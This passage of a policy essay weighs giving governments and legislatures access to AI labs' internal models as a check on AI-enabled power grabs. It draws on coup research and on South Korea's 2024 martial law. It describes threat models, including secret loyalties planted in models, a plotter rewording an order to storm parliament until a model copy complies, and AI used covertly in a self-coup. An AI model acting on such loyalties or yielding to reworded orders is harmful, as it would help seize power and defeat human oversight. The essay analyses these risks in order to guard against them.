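Even if De Bruin is right, parity could be worth having. If it cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.25, attempts would have to become more than 2.4 times as common for successful power grabs to become more frequent. But failed attempts can also do great harm. De Bruin finds that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. According to The Strategy Bridge, she compares a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with a 1965 coup there that led to civil war.

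A government with AI models resembles a counterweight because it has a source of strength the plotters don't command, but it differs in ways that matter for each of De Bruin's findings. Counterweights work mainly because they give some soldiers a reason to resist. A new regime might disband a presidential guard or treat it as a threat, so the guard's members have their own jobs to defend. A copy of a model gives nobody such a reason, though the officials who use it may already have one, depending on who they are. An intelligence agency could expect most governments to keep it on, whereas opposition parties, independent courts and newspapers might not survive a takeover. Giving these groups access may therefore be a more reliable check, as long as they can act on what they learn.

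The resentment effect is probably weaker. Executives may dislike handing over their best model, but they do not command soldiers who fear losing their pay to a rival unit. The risk of civil war also looks smaller if the government receives only models and the insiders have no armed force. But if both sides can use AI to disable networks, a long fight could damage hospitals, banks and power supplies that neither side meant to attack. We can't tell from the historical evidence how likely that is.

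### Opportunists and people who plan for years

Forethought's main reason to expect deterrence to work is that many potential plotters may be opportunists who would seize power if they easily could, but would not work for years to create the chance. Removing the easy chances might then prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could still get around the safeguards.

This is plausible for lab executives, since presumably few of them set out to overthrow a state. Davidson expects company leaders to increase their own power in small ways, but is less sure that any would do something as egregious as plant a secret loyalty. This is partly why he puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at only about 10%, a number he calls "very made up".

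The record of past coups gives the claim mixed support. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, an online analysis, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, or about one per country every 25 years, and about half succeeded. It argues that plotters act only when they have some assurance of success. This would make them opportunists, but the number of failures suggests that many plotters accepted poor odds or misjudged them.

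Some officers convincingly told Singh in interviews that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he later found that they had begun plotting, or at least considering a coup, years before. People like this may wait for a good opportunity, as an opportunist would, but they will also look for ways around a new safeguard. Forethought offers no data on how many potential plotters are of each kind, so its hope of preventing "the majority of coup attempts" is a guess.

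The evidence is better that plotters are less likely to act when a coup would gain them less. Singh told Democracy Paradox that there were about ten coup attempts a year during the Cold War, and fewer afterwards. Donors had begun to cut off money after coups, and regional organisations suspended the countries involved. Coups became less common, especially where these penalties were likely, and coup leaders began to insist that they had not staged a coup. Singh thinks the penalties probably helped, though others attribute the decline to the superpowers no longer stirring up coups.

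Those penalties reduce *V* rather than *p* because they make winning less rewarding. They would be harder to use against insiders who had taken control of the United States and its best AI, since few countries could cut them off without serious harm to themselves.

In the decision model, an insider chooses once whether to attempt a power grab. An opportunistic executive might instead take a series of steps, such as exempting themselves from a rule on model access, then moving some computing power out of view, then asking for a small change to the next model. They could do all this without thinking of themselves as a plotter, and might never consider the threat of prison for attempting a coup. Clear rules about the early steps, with modest penalties that officials would actually impose, could deter such an executive better than the threat of a severe response at the end.

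### Acting before the government is ready

A policy that will deter insiders next year may give them a reason to act this year. Suppose an insider would gain 10 from a successful power grab and lose 5 from a failed one, and thinks an attempt today has a 0.4 chance of success. Its expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5, or 1. If the insider expects next year's model to raise the chance to 0.6, waiting is better, because an attempt next year would be worth 4. Now suppose the government announces that it will have the same models next year, which would cut next year's chance to 0.25. Attacking next year would then be worth −1.25, so the insider would no longer wait. But attacking now is still worth 1, so the insider would rather attack now than not at all.

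The announcement has made an insider act instead of continuing to wait. Had they kept waiting, they might have lost their job, changed their mind or been caught, and any of these could have prevented the power grab without a new policy.

De Bruin's finding about the year after a ruler creates a new force is consistent with this danger, but resentment or an existing threat could also explain it. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to counterbalance despite the significant risk that the army will retaliate. It starts from recent research suggesting that timing is essential.

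The safest time to start giving the government access is while AI helps a plot so little that no attempt is worthwhile. In the example, that is while the insider's chance of success is below one third. Insiders would then have no reason to rush an attempt before access began, and the government would get each new model when they did. Forethought likewise wants its safeguards in place by the time AI can first meaningfully help with a coup. A government that starts later should keep the time between announcing the arrangement and receiving the models as short as possible. It could take the copy of the weights and prepare the chips first, then announce that the arrangement is already working.

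The same incentive arises whenever the government's access is about to improve. A lab's leaders might also expect a new president, a stricter law or a rival's model to end their opportunity. Nobody can remove all of these deadlines, but agencies can watch a lab more closely in the months before one.

### Making a response believable

The government's models will deter insiders less if insiders expect officials to hesitate. Like the insiders, officials must decide whether to act under uncertainty. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is genuine, *H* the harm that a timely response would prevent, and *C* the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when *q* exceeds *C* / (*H* + *C*). If a timely response would prevent 19 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm would do, officials should act on any warning with more than a 5% chance of being genuine.

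A power grab would harm the whole country, but an official deciding whether to act on a warning may also consider their own career, which they could lose by wrongly shutting down a leading AI company. If missing a real plot and acting on a false warning seem equally bad for them personally, they will wait until the warning is more likely right than wrong. An insider who understands this knows that officials may not step in even when a plot looks quite suspicious.

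Smaller first steps would reduce *C*. Officials might freeze changes to a model, copy the logs to a secure place or suspend one executive's access for 48 hours. They could reverse any of these steps if the warning proved false. The law would have to authorise the steps in advance, and the agency that runs the models would need to practise them beforehand with the people who can make arrests. Insiders who have seen an exercise succeed are more likely to expect officials to act on a real warning.

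Deterrence is also stronger if more than one body can respond. If three bodies each had an independent 50% chance of acting on a warning, the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three wait for the same president's approval, their decisions are not independent, so the chance could be as low as 50% and an insider would need to win over only one person.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state will hesitate to bid for dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. This threat does not depend on the rivals having equally capable models, and a government could carry it out much more easily against a lab on its own territory.

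A state loses little by disabling a rival's project, but a government that shuts down a domestic lab may lose AI that its own army and ministries rely on. Insiders who know this might doubt that it would ever carry out a threat to shut down their lab. If the government had its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it, it could keep supplying the army and ministries with AI while the lab was closed. The copy could therefore make the threat more believable, even if it were too old to beat the insiders' latest model in a direct contest.

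## When the government is the one that seizes power

If the government had its own copy of a lab's weights, nobody at the lab could withdraw the model from a president who misused it. The case for access therefore depends heavily on the recipient premise, that the government will not use the models to seize power or entrench itself. Forethought counts heads of state, military officials and lab leaders among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Giving internal models to the executive branch guards against the lab leaders, but it also gives the other two groups models they could use in a coup.

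### What a president could do with a lab's models

Lab insiders who want to take over a state must first get armed force and then persuade people to obey them. A president already commands soldiers, police and prosecutors, and officials routinely carry out presidential orders, so the president only has to stop the rest of the state from interfering. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this a self-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally paralyses other state institutions to gain more power or stay in office.

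Forethought describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI might help a head of state seize power. Citing national security, he moves all advanced AI development into a new agency and keeps the best models for himself. They help his party win landslide elections. He also uses them to watch the population, choose which opponents to take to court, and carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that he blames on a foreign power. He uses the attack to justify claiming emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature. The scenario depends on the models having superhuman political skill, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

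Less capable AI could still remove a practical limit on what governments do. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use because they lack the staff. A tax office that can audit only one return in a hundred cannot audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. With enough AI it could, and each audit might be lawful on its own.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, start from the hypothesis that AI will by default strengthen the executive branch at the expense of Congress and the courts. They are legal scholars, and they identify several checks that AI could weaken:

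- Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, partly because a later president's government could prosecute them. An AI agent has no such fear.
- Employees exposed the abuses at Abu Ghraib and leaked the Pentagon Papers. Developers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work.
- Judges can block an unlawful action only if they hear about it in time. AI agents could finish the job before the first hearing.
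- An AI agent can act online without revealing that it works for the government. A politician whose email it hacked might never learn whom to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose government AI, and they accept that a president has legitimate reasons to want officials to carry out the policies voters chose. But the same friction slows down both lawful and unlawful programmes.

A president could do much of this with models that anyone can buy. Access to internal models also gives the president a lead over the people who are supposed to check presidential power. Forethought's July 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that Executive Order 14409 gives some agencies privileged access for up to 30 days, while legislatures often lack both access and the capacity to oversee agencies.

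Thirty days is a small lead. At the current pace of progress, the agencies' model could handle tasks about 1.2 times as long as those the model it replaced could handle. But the argument for government access depends on much more access than the order provides. If agencies received each internal model on its first day and Congress waited six months for a public version, the agencies' models could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as those Congress's models could. If the lab never released the model, Congress would have to wait until some public model caught up.

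### How officers and officials stopped martial law in South Korea

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote on that demand at 01:02. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. In the translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the court said the prompt vote was possible only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

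Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, names some of the people who refused or stalled:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang controlled the airspace over Seoul. He turned down the army's helicopters three times because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun received an order to bring the lawmakers out. He told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands.
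- Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, a legal officer, reported that an order to the Army's 1st Corps was illegal. The corps sent no troops, although others did.
- Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, took a call from Yoon telling him to help arrest people on a list. He did nothing about it.

Kim's refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They arrived at 23:40, which left the soldiers 82 minutes before the vote instead of about two hours.

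Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, said he defied an order to drag out lawmakers because it was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The Korea Times (2024) reported that he halted the troops when field commanders told him, "We cannot proceed." Kwak had reason to present himself well, since prosecutors soon detained him on treason charges. In either account, people at more than one level of the army resisted the order.

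Many others obeyed. Police sealed off the Assembly and soldiers broke its windows. Troops entered the election commission and recorded its computer systems, even though all seven lawyers in the military counterintelligence command objected to a search. Won credits the national police chief with ignoring an order to arrest lawmakers, but Newsday reported that the Constitutional Court removed him for carrying out other orders he knew were unlawful. Weeks after lawmakers impeached him, Yoon used the presidential security forces to resist arrest.

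In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for resisting arrest and other offences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He was then also appealing against a life sentence for rebellion, which CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction* mentioned again in November. The prospect of punishment had not deterred Yoon from his attempt, but it may well have influenced the officers who stalled.

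### What automation would do to refusals

If software had controlled the airspace over Seoul and accepted the president's authority as sufficient reason, the helicopters would have had clearance on their first request, at 22:46. Forethought's July post uses the South Korean refusals to make this point, and warns that AI with no constraints, or with a personal loyalty to the leader, could remove that protection elsewhere.

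The protection would shrink even if the AI were as conscientious as the average officer. Imagine an order that must pass through ten people, any one of whom can stop it, and suppose each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.8^10,

or about 89%. Now replace all ten with copies of one model that refuses 20% of such orders. The copies will tend to make the same decision, so the chance of a refusal falls towards 20%.

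A plotter with a private copy of the army's model could also test an order to storm parliament on it a thousand times, changing the wording until the model complied. He couldn't rehearse this way with a colonel, because asking even once may end the plot. Forethought raises the related possibility that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that lead military AI systems to support a coup.

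The danger comes from using a lab's internal model to run airspace control, arrests or weapons, not merely from an agency receiving it. An agency could use the model to repair government networks or examine the lab for secret loyalties without replacing any soldiers. A government that kept people running airspace control, arrests and weapons could accept early access at much lower risk, though Forethought expects military competition to push governments towards automating that work.

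### When the lab and the president work together

Equal access is supposed to let the government and the lab restrain each other, so it fails if they are partners. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the lab's leaders win over the White House by sharing their secret, but the government could also start the partnership.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* observes that all the agencies that could check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch. They have an incentive to look for loyalty to a lab or a foreign power, but none to look for loyalty to the president. The executive branch also buys AI from the labs, controls chip exports and brings antitrust cases. An official who wanted a model that favoured the president could use these powers to press a lab to build one.

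The foundation cites as precedent the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The foundation adds that officials might not have to ask, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. It does not claim that anyone has asked a lab to plant a secret loyalty in a model, which would be a far bigger step than removing posts.

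In *Locked Down*, an essay on how national security agencies are taking control of AI, Anton Leicht describes the labs and the government as increasingly dependent on each other. The government needs the labs for its strategic lead and for a rising stock market, and the labs accept a lot of government control to keep competing. A corrupt bargain could build on this relationship, because a lab can train a model to be loyal to the president, and the president can protect the lab from prosecutors and competitors.

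The government has already used its influence to limit who else gets a model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that in spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations. Officials seemed to fear that people would misuse the model's cyber abilities, and they worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Both concerns are reasonable, but the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion. It later asked labs to withhold models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. A president who wanted to keep a model from Congress or the courts could make a similar request, and a friendly lab would have little reason to refuse.

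Official access has mixed effects on collusion between a president and a lab's leaders. Once a lab regularly delivers special versions of its models to agencies, one more attracts little attention. But a president who already holds the weights needs the lab's leaders less, so they have less to bargain with.

### Four ways to distribute the models

The table shows who can use a lab's best models and how this affects each kind of power grab. In the second row, the government has taken over development, as in a national AI project.

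| Who has the models | Power grab by lab leaders | Power grab by the president | Joint power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders alone | Easiest, because nobody can match or examine their models | Harder, because the president needs the lab's help to use them | Possible if the lab agrees, and hard for anyone else to detect |
| Executive branch alone | Harder, though the project's technical chiefs could still plant loyalties | Easiest, because no independent lab can refuse or expose it | Easy to arrange, because the project's chiefs already work for the president |
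| Both | Harder, if officials are willing to use the models against the lab | Easier than if the lab alone had them, especially if the government holds the weights | Easy to hide, because the only two bodies able to check each other are partners |
| Both, plus the legislature, courts, auditors and opposition parties | Hardest, because a plotter must fool several independent groups | Harder, though the president still commands the army and police | Hardest, because the partners must deceive or exclude all the others |

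The narrow policy of giving agencies the lab's models is a move from the first row to the third. Whether it makes a country safer depends on how much it changes each risk. Suppose that over ten years the chance of a power grab by lab leaders is 3%, and the chance of one involving the president, alone or with the lab, is 2%. If giving the executive branch access cut the first risk to 1% but raised the second above 4%, a power grab would become more likely overall. Nobody has reliable estimates of any of these numbers, but the example shows that a policy can reduce the risk from lab leaders and still be a mistake.

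### Giving models to the president's opponents

Forethought mainly proposes the fourth row, access for both the executive and the legislature, including people from every major party. Legislators could then ask a model the questions a president's lawyers might be asking, such as which emergency laws leave the most room for abuse. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI might help Congress draft and negotiate laws fast enough to respond to an abuse, and help judges keep pace with an automated government.

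Access to models alone would not be enough. South Korea's lawmakers needed the legal power to demand an end to martial law, and they had to get into the parliament building to use it. Congress is also slower to act than a president because its members must agree, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that members tend to be more loyal to their party than to Congress. If the president's party controls a committee, it may choose not to use the committee's model for anything awkward for the president. Opposition parties therefore need access that doesn't go through the majority.

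They also need privacy from the government. If a federal agency hosted the model for an opposition party, officials could read the party's questions and infer its plans, or cut off its access during an election. The lab would be an equally bad host if its leaders were working with the president. An independent body could run the service on its own chips, which would cost more but keep both likely plotters, the government and the lab, from controlling it.

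The Foundation for American Innovation recommends a smaller, easier step. It wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The evaluator would test whether the models that officials use are loyal to the law. Labs might welcome it, since a lab under pressure to plant a loyalty could answer that the evaluator would probably find it. That answer may be optimistic, because auditors with limited access have often missed planted loyalties in experiments. To make it credible, the evaluator would need access to training data and the model's internals.

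### Records, refusals and several suppliers

Sharing records of how agencies use AI could work even where sharing models would be too dangerous. Many government contracts currently forbid labs to keep such records. In a July post, Forethought proposes a legal duty to log all government use of AI, with automatic alerts to a court or congressional committee when something looks suspicious. It argues that AI agents are in principle easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning as they work.

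The proposal works only if the logs are complete. An agency that held the weights could run a second copy and log nothing, so reviewers would also need to know what the government's AI chips were doing. Several bodies should receive the records directly, since a single reviewer answering to the president could ignore an alert or delay it.

Models could also refuse unlawful orders themselves. Forethought wants developers to train government AI to follow the law, but acknowledges that it is hard to decide who interprets the law when officials disagree. If the model defers to the people who wrote its rules, they gain too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, somebody may find a loophole. In South Korea, the Constitutional Court ruled on martial law four months after it was declared, whereas a model in the chain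 of command would have had minutes to decide whether to obey.

However, Kim Moon-sang stopped the helicopters without relying on a theory of the constitution. He asked what they were for and refused when he got no clear answer. A developer could train a model to insist on procedure in the same way. Forethought proposes other simple limits, such as forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on citizens inside the country and capping how many such weapons one person can command. Rules like these would miss some abuses, but they would leave a plotter less room to argue about what they mean.

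Building refusals into the government's model conflicts with the case for access, which calls for as few restrictions as the insiders have. A helpful-only model, which follows instructions without refusing, would match the insiders' version, but it would also obey a president who ordered it to plan mass arrests. A government could limit this risk by giving the unrestricted version only to a small team that tests labs and defends networks, with observers from outside the executive branch. It would use law-following versions for everything else. The team would have to stay separate from anyone with the power to arrest people or command troops, and that separation would slow its response to a real plot by insiders.

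Using several suppliers protects a government from a loyalty that one lab has planted in its models. It offers much less protection from a president, who can give the work to whichever supplier objects least. When the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic over two restrictions on Claude, it still had other labs it could use. By spring 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted terms that let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful governmental purpose, according to Transformer.

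A limit that Congress imposed on every supplier would not have this weakness. Forethought says that only a Defense Department directive currently governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. Forethought sees Congress's annual defence and intelligence bills as the most realistic place to write permanent limits into law.

### What wider sharing costs

Every additional holder of a model is another target for thieves. If ten organisations each had an independent 2% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 18%. Most recipients would not need the weights, since they could use a model on someone else's servers, but a thief could still steal their passwords. Recipients might also misuse the models. A political party with a strong cyber model could break into its rival's email, and a court clerk could sell access.

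Deciding access separately for each capability, as Forethought advises, would reduce these drawbacks. Legislators could use strategy models themselves but only supervise how agencies use models that design weapons. That would leave the president with an advantage in the capabilities most useful for a violent takeover, so the supervision would have to be good.

Secrecy makes good supervision difficult. Leicht describes how classification reinforces itself. Once information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and security to handle it, and outsiders cannot check whether this is true. He expects the NSA to gain power by seeing models first. If it found something worrying in a model, it could delay the release by taking longer over its tests, without formally blocking it.

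Leicht thinks the national security risks are real and that more state control is coming whatever its critics say. He would spread that control by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law before the next crisis, and building up outside evaluators until they can test models better than the NSA. His point about timing is persuasive, because laws written in a panic tend to give the executive branch more power, as he says the Patriot Act did. The evaluators are a weaker safeguard while they depend on contracts with the labs and have no right to see classified work.

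### Whether a lab's monopoly would be worse

Some people would accept the risk of giving the executive branch privileged access because they think leaving the models solely with the labs is worse. Voters can remove a president, judges can overrule one and legislators can impeach one, but none of them chose the head of an AI lab. Shakeel Hashim writes in Transformer that private companies should not decide on their own how to use capabilities that affect national security, though he dislikes the improvised way the White House stepped in. A lab's leaders can also still offer its models to a president they like.

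The opposite view starts from how much power the state already has. Forethought's July post argues that automation poses a unique problem in government because of government's size and its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. A lab's leaders, by contrast, have no army, and the police can arrest them. Elections and courts are a reason to trust presidents with AI only while they work, and a president planning a self-coup would try to disable them first.

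For now the second view seems stronger. A president needs people already under presidential command to obey one more order, while lab insiders have no force and would have to build or capture one. That could change quickly if AI began to speed up its own development out of public view, because insiders might then gain the means to resist arrest before officials understood what had happened. Waiting until then to give the government any access would also be risky.

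A government can reduce both dangers by making its own access conditional on its critics' access. For example, a law could bar agencies from using an internal model until a body that answers to Congress and includes opposition members can use it too. A sitting administration has little reason to want such a rule, but its supporters might, because they can't be sure who will inherit its powers. Hashim points out that Republicans who are happy with the White House's discretion over AI will feel differently if Democrats win in 2028.
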